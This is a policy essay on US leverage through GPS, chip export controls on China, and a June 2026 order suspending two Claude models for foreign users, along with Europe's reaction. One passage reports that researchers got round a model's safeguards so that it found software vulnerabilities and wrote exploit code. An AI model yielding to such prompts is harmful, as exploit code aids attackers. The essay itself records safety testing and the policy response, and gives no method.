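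American adversaries also have an alternative. RNT Foundation's *Bogus claim in Al Jazeera* (2026), a commentary by an American group that promotes reliable navigation, called Iran's use of China's BeiDou system instead of GPS "old news," since anyone can use BeiDou. China gives Pakistan military-grade BeiDou signals, according to The Space Review. To deny an enemy satellite navigation, the United States now has to jam several systems at once, which it can do only where it can bring jammers within range.

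India is more exposed because it still can't safely rely on NavIC, the alternative to GPS it approved twenty years ago. According to ThePrint, a minister told India's parliament that only four of the 11 NavIC satellites could provide positions. A receiver normally needs at least four.

GPS is still widely used because people can adopt another system without giving up GPS. A bank that moves its payments to a new network takes business away from the old one, but a phone can use Galileo and GPS together, and it gets a more accurate position by doing so. The number of people using GPS is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the United States could do by withholding it.

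Restraint probably helped keep those users. Galileo's designers were aiming for accuracy of about four meters. If GPS had still been off by up to 100 meters when Galileo arrived, receiver makers would have had good reason to rely on Galileo and treat GPS as a backup.

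## Have chip export controls weakened the American hold on Chinese AI?

The United States has been much less restrained with chips than with GPS, and has repeatedly restricted Chinese companies' access to chips since 2018. Jensen Huang, who ran the American chip designer Nvidia until November 2026, said that Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Its share was down to 34 percent in the first half of 2026. It looks as if using the controls has weakened the American hold, but China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry in 2014, and any supplier loses market share when its government stops it from selling.

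### How each restriction led to the next

In 2018 the first Trump administration barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American products because it had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. The next year it cut off ZTE's larger rival, Huawei, to keep Huawei's equipment out of the world's 5G phone networks. Other Chinese companies could avoid ZTE's punishment by obeying the sanctions, but it was much less clear how a successful one could avoid Huawei's. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of today's controls with those of the Cold War, describes how Huawei adapted by building its 5G base stations with 28-nanometer chips instead of the 7-nanometer ones it could no longer get. (A lower number generally means a newer process that fits more circuits onto a chip.)

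Most other Chinese companies could still buy the best AI chips, so in October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China as a whole. The rules covered Nvidia's most powerful chips, the A100 and H100, and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, slower versions that stayed within the limits, and Chinese companies ordered more than $5 billion worth of Nvidia's chips for 2023 and 2024. One expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more H800s to match what an American company did with 1,000 H100s.

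In October 2023 the government tightened the limits to cover the slower versions. It also required licenses for exports to 43 more countries, some of which had suddenly begun trading far more chips. Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply. Chinese companies were meanwhile buying huge quantities of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips that keep an AI processor supplied with data. In December 2024 the government restricted HBM too, along with 24 types of chipmaking equipment.

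The second Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, which cost the company $5.5 billion, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, an article from the Washington think tank ITIF. Within months the administration reversed the ban in return for a share of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell China the stronger H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

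Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers, but the November 2026 rule limits this. According to Morrison Foerster, a license is now necessary if a data center, or a linked group of them, gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's published specifications imply about 15,800 units for an H200, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days to get a license. Officials also feared that chips were passing through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to China, so the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to those countries unless the buyer is American-owned.

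Most of these rules closed a loophole in an earlier one. The analyst Gregory Allen, quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, observes that buyers and sellers look for loopholes every day, while the US government has managed about one update a year. But the changes also meant that customers could not rely on the published limits. Nvidia designed the H800 to meet the 2022 limits and the H20 to meet the 2023 limits, and the government then banned both. A Chinese cloud company that had planned around a permitted chip learned that permission could end at any time. ITIF complains that the bans were unfair to Nvidia as well.

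### What market shares measure

Estimates of how far Chinese chips have replaced American ones vary widely. According to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, down 44 percent from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Four other Chinese suppliers together had another 19 percent of the market. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the research firm TrendForce had projected a 50 percent share for Chinese makers in 2026. But TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August, put them on track for nearly 90 percent of the high-end market. The table adds estimates by the brokerage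 Bernstein and shipment data for 2025, both from Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, and IDC's 2025 figure for Chinese makers from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026).

| Share of China's AI chip market | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Bernstein's estimates | 66% | 40% | 8% (forecast) |
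| Nvidia, by number of chips | – | 55% | 34% (first half) |
| Chinese makers, IDC | – | 41% | at least 47% (first half) |
| Chinese makers, TrendForce's earlier forecast | – | – | 50% |
| Chinese makers, TrendForce's August forecast, high-end chips only | – | – | nearly 90% |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent share, or whether they included its newest chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, and Huang said in May that Nvidia's share was zero. The 678,000 chips IDC counted presumably include some that reached China by other routes.

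A more basic problem with market share is that the Chinese share rises when Washington restricts American sales, even if Chinese factories make no more chips. Suppose American companies sell China 80 chips a year and Chinese companies sell 20. If Washington cuts American sales to 20, the Chinese share rises from 20 to 50 percent, although China gets 60 fewer chips a year.

Chinese chip production has grown, but not by enough to make up for the fall in Nvidia's shipments to China. Those shipments fell by about 530,000 chips between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose by about half as much. IDC's percentages imply that all suppliers together shipped about 2 million chips in the first half of 2026. That is the same pace as in 2025, when they shipped about 4 million over the full year, even though Chinese companies wanted much more computing power.

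The shortage has limited what those companies can offer. According to an analysis in favor of tighter controls, published by the Asia Society, the Chinese developer Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20 percent of their earlier daily level because its servers could not keep up. American leverage over Chinese AI has therefore fallen much less than Nvidia's market share, because China is still worse off without the chips it cannot buy.

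### Where China still needs foreign suppliers

Analysts cited by ABC News say Huawei's best commercial AI chips, the Ascend 950 series, are roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Tom's Hardware has estimated that Chinese data center chips are five to ten years behind Nvidia's and AMD's. The two judgments are hard to reconcile, because the H200 only went on sale in 2024. Matching the H200 on some measures is also easier than making millions of comparable chips at a reasonable cost.

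China's chip factories are probably a bigger constraint than its chip designs. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, can't buy ASML's EUV machines, so it uses older DUV machines to make 7-nanometer chips and some 5-nanometer ones. The Asia Society analysis cites estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometer process costs 40 to 50 percent more than that of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and that SMIC's yield is about a third of TSMC's. If the cost figure is per wafer (the silicon disc that is cut into chips), each working chip costs SMIC more than four times as much as it costs TSMC. Huawei can still sell at a competitive price, because Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make and the Chinese government can cover losses.

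China has made more progress with the machines that etch silicon and deposit thin films on it. CSIS reports that Chinese companies supplied only 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China before the controls, but 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. Their share of etching and film deposition equipment has reached 40 percent. Most of this equipment probably goes to factories making older kinds of chips. CSIS also mentions reports that scientists in a secure Shenzhen laboratory have developed an EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. If these reports are true, China is closer to replacing ASML, but one machine built partly from ASML parts is not enough to supply its chip industry.

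Memory may be the tightest limit now. According to the Asia Society analysis, Chinese companies can't make enough HBM, or do enough advanced packaging, to build AI chips at the American pace. They could buy HBM freely until December 2024, so some Chinese chips sold since then may contain stockpiled foreign memory. If so, recent output overstates what China can sustain. According to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, China's share of the world market for all memory chips rose from almost nothing to 5 percent in five years, but HBM is harder to make than ordinary memory.

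Most AI developers write programs that rely on CUDA, Nvidia's set of programming tools, so a company that moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite and test much of its code. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese chips have more than half the market, while Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. But a company that has already rewritten its software for Huawei has less reason to return to Nvidia.

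Chip design software is easier to get illicitly. Students at one of China's leading chip schools told a researcher that they used restricted American design software through back channels or special licenses, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They then sent their designs to TSMC for manufacturing.

### Smuggled and rented chips

No reliable total exists for the chips that reach China illegally, but the known cases are large. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites journalists who found $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips during the second Trump administration. Singapore charged three men with deceiving the suppliers of $390 million worth of servers that contained restricted chips and went on to Malaysia. The Asia Society analysis cites an American indictment over $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, and says smugglers could defeat the controls just by relabeling shipments in a rented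 warehouse. For comparison, Nvidia's licensed sales of H200-class chips to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026.

Huawei used deception to get chips made as well as to buy them. According to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls*, it reportedly used shell companies to trick TSMC into making 2 million chiplets, the main pieces of silicon in its Ascend processors. The next Ascend model, the 910C, uses two chiplets, so Huawei had enough for up to a million processors. TSMC stopped production when it discovered the fraud.

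Smuggling leaves Chinese buyers partly dependent on American chips, but it hides how many they have. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* notes that American and allied companies with a smaller presence in China also know less about what its chip industry is doing.

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. The Asia Society analysis favors the requirement because it would make the existing controls work better without extending them to more products. Location checks might also give Chinese buyers another reason to distrust American chips.

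Even accurate customs records miss rented computing power, because no chips are shipped to the renter. Emily Weinstein, an export control researcher, pointed out in 2023 that a Chinese company could legally use Nvidia's A100 through any cloud provider. The government took a first step in 2024 by issuing guidelines that asked cloud companies to identify foreign customers. The 90-day deadline in the November 2026 rule should reveal how many data centers were selling large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, except for any that don't apply for a license.

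### Would this have happened without the controls?

China was planning and funding its chip industry long before the export controls of October 2022. It created national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in 2024, according to ITIF. Made in China 2025, an industrial program launched in 2015, aimed to have Chinese companies supply 70 percent of the country's chips by 2025. China also came to supply about 80 percent of the world's solar cell exports and lithium-ion batteries, although nobody had cut it off from either. This is good evidence that American reach would have declined somewhat even without the controls.

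But the chip program went badly for years. Chinese companies supplied only about 30 percent of the country's chips in 2025, far below the target. Customers preferred foreign products because they worked better, and seven years of subsidies had left Chinese equipment makers with a small share of their home market in 2021. That share then rose quickly. CSIS argues that the controls convinced Chinese chip buyers that foreign supplies might stop, which the subsidies could not do. In the rule pL > F, the controls raised p after years of Chinese subsidies had lowered F.

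The timing supports this, though less clearly than it first appears. The factories and engineers funded by the early subsidies would have started to produce results in the 2020s anyway, and the AI boom began just after the October 2022 rules. The United States was also already putting pressure on China before 2022. China created its second chip fund after the ZTE ban and in the same year that Washington cut off Huawei, so part of that money may have been a response to those earlier restrictions.

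The short-term damage from the controls is also hard to separate from the effects of other causes. CSIS notes that Chinese chip output fell 9.8 percent in 2022, the first decline in several years. The controls can't have caused much of that decline, because they only took effect that October.

China also bought more of its older-generation chips at home, even though the controls mostly didn't cover them. CSIS gives several reasons, including government pressure, better Chinese products and fear of future American controls. Only the last of these would be erosion through use, and nobody has measured how much it contributed.

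Evidence from individual companies is scarce but more direct. American equipment makers told CSIS in 2025 that their sales to China were often still rising, but more slowly than they would be if Chinese factories weren't deliberately removing American machines from their production lines. However, these companies want looser controls, and CSIS doesn't put a number on the lost growth.

Huang blamed the controls for handing Huawei a market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网. ITIF argues more broadly that by shutting out American companies, Washington gave Chinese ones both the incentive and the customers to replace them. Its example is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC, moved production of its Ascend chips to mainland China, and had an improved version by 2022. The TSMC fraud weakens that example, since part of Huawei's later progress depended on Taiwanese factories.

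The Asia Society analysis replies that American controls did not create China's wish for self-sufficiency. That is true, but it doesn't answer the claim that the controls sped up China's progress toward it. Its stronger argument is that the controls forced Chinese companies to use worse chips during the years when AI was growing fastest. It counts this as a success and argues that the H20 and H200 licenses wasted some of the benefit.

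Both sides could be right about different parts of the supply chain. The controls on AI chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many chips Huawei could make for them. ITIF itself supports keeping the most advanced lithography machines out of China, arguing that it's "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." So the dispute is mainly about finished chips, where the case that controls have weakened American leverage is strongest. The controls on EUV lithography machines may even have preserved American and allied leverage, because China would probably know more about running the machines if it had been buying them for years.

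China has also retaliated with rare earth controls, which led Washington to suspend some chip-related restrictions in 2025. Such retaliation can limit the use of a lever even where China has no substitute for the restricted technology.

### How other countries reacted

The United States has also given countries other than China reason to worry. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that about 120 countries, including Israel, India and Singapore, could buy. ITIF warned that this would push them toward Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule and formally repealed most of it in November 2026, but the document that repealed it also imposed the new license requirements on Singapore and four other countries.

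So far Huawei has had few chips to offer such customers because it can't meet demand at home. According to the Asia Society analysis, if Chinese companies bought more chips from Nvidia, Huawei could export the ones it would otherwise have sold them. A bystander that wants to leave the American system may have to wait until Chinese factories can produce more chips.

### What Cold War controls showed

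The United States and its allies also restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated their restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which included most NATO members and Japan. CoCom worked by informal agreement, and members could ask for exceptions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how these exceptions grew to thousands a year in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved.

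One member's cheating also encouraged others. The Japanese company Toshiba Machine refused Soviet requests for advanced milling machines until it learned that French companies were selling similar ones. It then joined a Norwegian firm in supplying machines that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers, which made the submarines much harder to track.

The Soviet Union put most of its effort into evasion. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Using documents from a defector, the US Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. In 1978, a department official had estimated that controls contributed to a lead of two to five years in electronics. Both figures come from a department that ran or supported the controls, and neither shows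 how much of the lead was due to the controls rather than the weaknesses of Soviet industry.

Even so, the Soviet Union did not build a chip industry that could rival the West's during CoCom's 45 years, though it had as strong a motive as China has now. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, which they risked missing if they tried out new technology. Stolen designs were also out of date by the time engineers had copied them. In the chemical industry, imports of Western equipment left the Soviet Union more dependent. Managers at one plant even made their British supplier specify how many times to turn a valve and in which direction.

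This is evidence that cutting off a country doesn't always produce a competitor, because the country also has to be able to build one. China is much better placed to do that than the Soviet Union was. Its companies compete for customers, work with foreign suppliers and have often improved on technology they acquired. Enforcing the controls is also harder than it was in the Cold War. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls* points out that chips are small, while many of the goods restricted then were large and slow to change, like aircraft engines. It also notes that the United States traded little with the Soviet Union besides grain.

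### Would selling chips keep China dependent?

Supporters of sales argue that a country using Nvidia's chips and CUDA will be slower to develop its own. The H200 licenses tested whether China would buy the chips. In January, TrendForce's *China’s CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2026) predicted that Chinese cloud companies and server makers would be keen to buy them, and they seem to have been. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), US records show that companies applied to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000 by May.

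The obstacle was the Chinese government, which encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary," according to CSIS. In August the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, reportedly had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Later that month Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping the chips to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

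Clayton and colleagues' model predicts this kind of split between companies and their government. Each company wants the better chip, while the government is willing to make its companies worse off for a time so that a domestic system can grow. Beijing's refusal also suggests it took the supporters' argument seriously. If H200 imports posed no threat to Huawei, Beijing would have had little reason to turn down computing power its companies badly wanted.

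The offer might have had more effect before 2022, when Chinese companies had done little to adapt their software to Huawei's chips and Beijing was struggling to interest them in domestic ones. By 2026 the government could guarantee Huawei a market. China plans to spend about two trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years, with Chinese companies supplying at least 80 percent of the core technology, according to TrendForce. Huawei can also sell every AI chip it makes while demand exceeds supply. More American chips would therefore mostly add to China's computing power and take few sales from Huawei.

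Selling finished chips is also a poor way to keep leverage over a buyer that plans to stop depending on American suppliers, because the chips already delivered keep working. Renting them out would preserve more leverage, because access could be cut off later.

Beijing made companies keep most of their H200s abroad, where American rules could still affect them. A data center that used even 1,000 of these chips for a Chinese company would exceed the limit in the November rule.

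## What did the June 2026 cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 change?

Chinese companies have had years to respond to American chip controls. The US order on two Claude models lasted only eighteen days, and by early December 2026 less than six months had passed since it began. The episode is still useful evidence because the order affected every American ally at once and because a company can switch AI models much faster than a country can build a chip industry.

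### From release to recall and back

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for defending software against attack.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), the government had never before used export controls to withdraw an AI model already in service.

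The government cited national security. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified a number of software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials had some reason to worry, since Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model behind stronger safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards would give the public something close to Mythos.

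Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to it. It said the Amazon technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit code. If Anthropic is right, a hostile state could already get elsewhere anything the order kept from it. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic also argued that recalling models over flaws this narrow would essentially stop new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. The technical account comes from Anthropic, which had a product to defend.

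Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations. It lifted the order on June 30, and access began to return on July 1. Anthropic also promised to expand the government's early access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help test them and computing power for government research.

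The lever therefore worked well on the company that received the order, but foreign customers had less reason to feel reassured. According to Fortune, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. A foreign customer, such as a hospital in Lyon, had no part in those talks and can do little to make a model serve American interests.

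### Why Americans lost access too

The order applied to people based on their citizenship, wherever they were, and Anthropic had no quick way to check users' citizenship. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have let a French engineer in Boston keep access, which the order prohibited, and needlessly cut off an American in Paris. Turning the models off for everyone was the only sure way to comply immediately.

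This made the order more damaging for Washington, because American companies lost the models as well. That damage gives foreigners some protection, but the protection may not last. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide to the order by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer that can sort its users by citizenship could obey the next order without cutting off any Americans. Governments probably use a lever more readily when it doesn't affect their own voters, so foreign customers would then have more reason to prepare for a cut-off than they did in June.

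### Calls for independence and requests for access

European politicians reacted within days. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British member of Parliament Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. The direct harm was probably small, because they had had access for only three days, so few can have come to depend on it, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, gave a better account of the shock. She told Nolan that Europeans had always known about their dependence "but never really felt" it.

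The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for European preference in public purchasing and for governments to set aside some publicly funded computing power for European frontier research. The council also saw a chance to recruit foreign developers at American companies, since the order had applied to them too. It said that hosting American services in French data centers might help France negotiate, but warned that this would not stop Washington from ordering the operator to switch the services off.

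G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week and reportedly discussed a channel to restore access for "trusted partners," meaning vetted allies and companies. European leaders did not intend to confront President Trump over the order, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*. Chavez concludes that the allies mainly wanted better access to American AI, whatever they said about sovereignty.

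The European Union's next move supports him, because it tied the EU more closely to the United States within weeks of the American cut-off. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance for building AI supply chains without China. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that France dropped its objections after getting informal guarantees that members would not have to copy American chip export controls. Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration and asked above all for guaranteed access to advanced American chips and models, but he did not get it.

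India had joined the alliance in February, at an AI summit in New Delhi where delegates were also discussing a coalition of "middle powers" that would depend less on the United States. A country can belong to the alliance and also join such a coalition. By October the EU and Canada were looking for a closer partnership, which Reiners interprets as an attempt to gain bargaining power and explore alternatives to American AI. The idea of a middle-power coalition was already circulating before the order, as the New Delhi discussions show.

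### What was already under way

The European Commission published the largest European program on June 3, nine days before the order. It is a package of proposed laws and investments on chips, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. One proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. It would also sort cloud and AI services into four levels by how well they resist foreign interference, and government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work. The Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, said one aim was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

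All of this came before the June order, so none of it can be a response to that order, but some of it may be a response to earlier American actions. Reiners thinks that chip export controls under both Biden and Trump had increased European support for relying less on the United States. Nolan also mentions tariffs and Trump's demand for Greenland. A country can learn from seeing a lever used on another country, over another product, and Europe seems to have done so before June.

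The package was also weaker than its headline figure of €422 billion over ten years suggested. The Commission had not confirmed who would pay. Only about 10 percent of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty requirement, while suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had diluted it under American pressure. A stricter, funded version of this law would be one sign that the June order had greatly changed European governments' priorities.

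The clearest move by investors after June was a funding round for Mistral, a French company that develops open-weight models. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that it raised €3 billion on September 8 at a valuation of around €21 billion. Samsung and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund invested in the company for the first time. Mistral's finance chief said customers needed to protect their access because politics had affected it before.

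The funding round was already under discussion when the cut-off was ordered. On June 12, the day of the order, Bloomberg reported that Mistral was seeking €3 billion at a valuation of about €20 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mistral reportedly seeking $3.5B funding round amid physics AI push* (2026). The final round was the same size and the valuation was only about 5 percent higher, so the cut-off doesn't seem to have made investors value the company much more highly. It may still have helped Mistral close the deal or attract public money, since negotiations like these can fail.

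Timing also makes it hard to attribute French public contracts to the order. By the week of the G7 meeting, France had decided to drop the American software company Palantir at its intelligence agency and had promised every civil servant an assistant built on Mistral's models. Mistral also had a five-year deal to supply AI for French nuclear operations. Governments rarely negotiate such arrangements in five days, so most of this work probably came before the order.

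In July, after the order had ended, Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe. The deal strengthens Mistral, which European politicians see as their alternative to American suppliers, but also gives an American company a bigger role in that alternative.

### Did users switch to open-weight models?

If the order frightened many users, open-weight models should have gained share soon afterward. The best public figures come from the model-routing service OpenRouter. The table combines snapshots from CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), Fortune (2026), Akimitsu and the investor Tunguz.

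| Date in 2026 | Models counted | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| April 14 | Chinese models, among the nine largest developers | 52% |
| By June 2 | Open-weight models from all countries | 69.1% |
| July | Chinese open-weight models | About 66% |
| August 21 | All Chinese models | More than 60% |

Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write. The four figures count different things, so small differences between them are not meaningful, but there is no sign of a jump in the Chinese share after June 12. Most of the growth came earlier. In CodeSOTA's data, the Chinese share rose from 15 to 52 percent in the year to April.

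Price explains much of that rise. Chinese models can cost up to 50 times less than American ones, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). By mid-July, Chinese models accounted for a record 58 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, though these companies had much less reason than foreign users to fear an American export control. A better test of the order's effect would compare American and foreign users week by week through June. If fear of another cut-off mattered, foreign users should have shifted more towards Chinese models than American users did.

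OpenRouter is also a small and unusual sample. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, estimates that it handles 1 to 2 percent of the world's language model use and notes that it attracts people who like open models. Counting tokens understates spending on American models, whose tokens can cost 10 to 30 times more.

Still, an OpenRouter customer can change models in minutes, so ten weeks was plenty of time for a mass switch. The lack of one is fair evidence about software developers, but not about banks and ministries, which may be waiting for their contracts to end, or about new data centers, which will take years to build whether or not the order inspired them. A company could also have downloaded an open model in June, tested it and kept it for an emergency. That would reduce American leverage without showing up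 in the token figures.

### How good is the fallback?

The harm an American cut-off does depends on how much worse the next best model is. Suppose a company would lose 100 if it had no AI, but only 10 if it had to use a model a few months behind the leading ones. If it has such a model ready, it loses 10 in a cut-off.

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The gap can be shorter on individual tests. On July 18, less than six weeks after Fable's release, Axios reported that a new Moonshot model rivaled Fable on key benchmarks.

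Cybersecurity is an exception. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in that field. Nolan (2026) reports in *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* that European companies and governments had wanted Mythos because it could find flaws in their software before attackers did. A model half a year out of date may be a poor replacement for a team defending a power grid if the attacker has a newer one. So the lever has kept most of its effect in the field where the government chose to use it, though any single model's advantage will probably disappear within months.

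Mistral offers Europeans a supplier outside American jurisdiction, but a weaker one. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, admitted in June that the company did not have the best language models. Anthropic's valuation in September was nearly 40 times Mistral's, which suggests it can spend far more on computing power. France plans to give its civil servants Mistral's top model on security grounds, but Estonian researchers ranked it around 47th of 60 at filtering out Russian disinformation, according to The Next Web.

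Mistral also depends on the United States for chips and some cloud computing. A customer that has downloaded one of its models and runs it on its own machines is safe from an order like the one in June, and chips already in Europe would keep working. But if Washington blocked sales of new ones, Mistral would have trouble training its next model, and its customers' fallback would slowly get worse.

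Europeans have not agreed on how much to spend on closing the gap. Wachter questioned whether an all-out race was worth the cost if European models were only a few percentage points behind, and suggested smaller models that need less computing power. In October the heads of Mistral and the German translation company DeepL publicly argued against Europe giving up on frontier AI. Mistral's Mensch warned that Europe would be left with "leftovers," according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

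### The Chinese exit

Chinese open-weight models are better than Mistral's by most accounts and cheap to run. Reiners thinks Europeans may find them irresistible, even though EU governments have recently become much warier of Chinese technology. The OpenRouter figures don't show European users separately, so it is unclear how many European companies have switched to Chinese models.

China could also close it. In October 2026 it issued draft controls on exporting model weights (Announcement No. 48). Such controls could not disable models already downloaded in Europe, but they could keep newer versions from leaving China. If the best open model is three months behind the frontier today and no better one becomes available, a European user who relies on it will be about fifteen months behind in a year. Other developers could partly fill the gap. Mistral publishes its weights, and Axios reports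 that the American startup Thinking Machines released an open-weight model in July.

Strict Chinese controls would therefore restore some of the American lever's power, because anyone leaving American models would have fewer alternatives. The controls would also give Europeans a reason to distrust both suppliers. A company that has seen the US withdraw one model and China prepare to withhold the next has more reason to pay for a European model, even if it's worse.

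The American cut-off could also have slowed Chinese developers by making it harder to train their models on the answers of better American ones. The French council says Chinese laboratories almost certainly narrowed the gap through this technique, called distillation. It describes the June order as partly an attempt to prevent distillation, although Anthropic understood the reason to be the jailbreak. A long cut-off might have preserved some of the American lead, but this one was probably too short.

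### Are Europe's fears overblown?

Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, describes the June order as a hasty reaction to an alleged jailbreak, for which export controls were the only tool available. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could find better ways than forcing its most profitable companies to shut off their services.

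He is probably right about the motive. Nobody asked Europe for a concession in June, and an administration that wanted one would have had little reason to cut off Americans as well. But a customer's loss doesn't depend on why the service stopped. An accidental cut-off may be harder to guard against than a deliberate threat, since a government that wants something will usually say what it is. A European bank could not have kept Fable by behaving differently, so it has to treat another order as a risk it can't control, though it can reasonably think the risk is small.

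That argument supports Reiners's proposed remedy better than it supports his reassurance. He wants Washington to guarantee Europeans access to American AI technology. Washington would give up little by doing so if it never intended to coerce them, and they would have less incentive to build or buy something else. Chavez reports that the Trump administration has already made such a promise to the United Arab Emirates, assuring it of continued access to American chips as long as it follows agreed security rules, and that officials called the commitment "ironclad." The EU asked for a similar commitment and didn't get it.

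Promises by American companies offer limited protection against a cut-off. Microsoft has pledged to fight any order to suspend its European services, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it has to suspend them. Amazon runs a separate European cloud with staff who live in the EU. These measures could delay a cut-off and help customers survive it, but a contract can't exempt an American company from American law.

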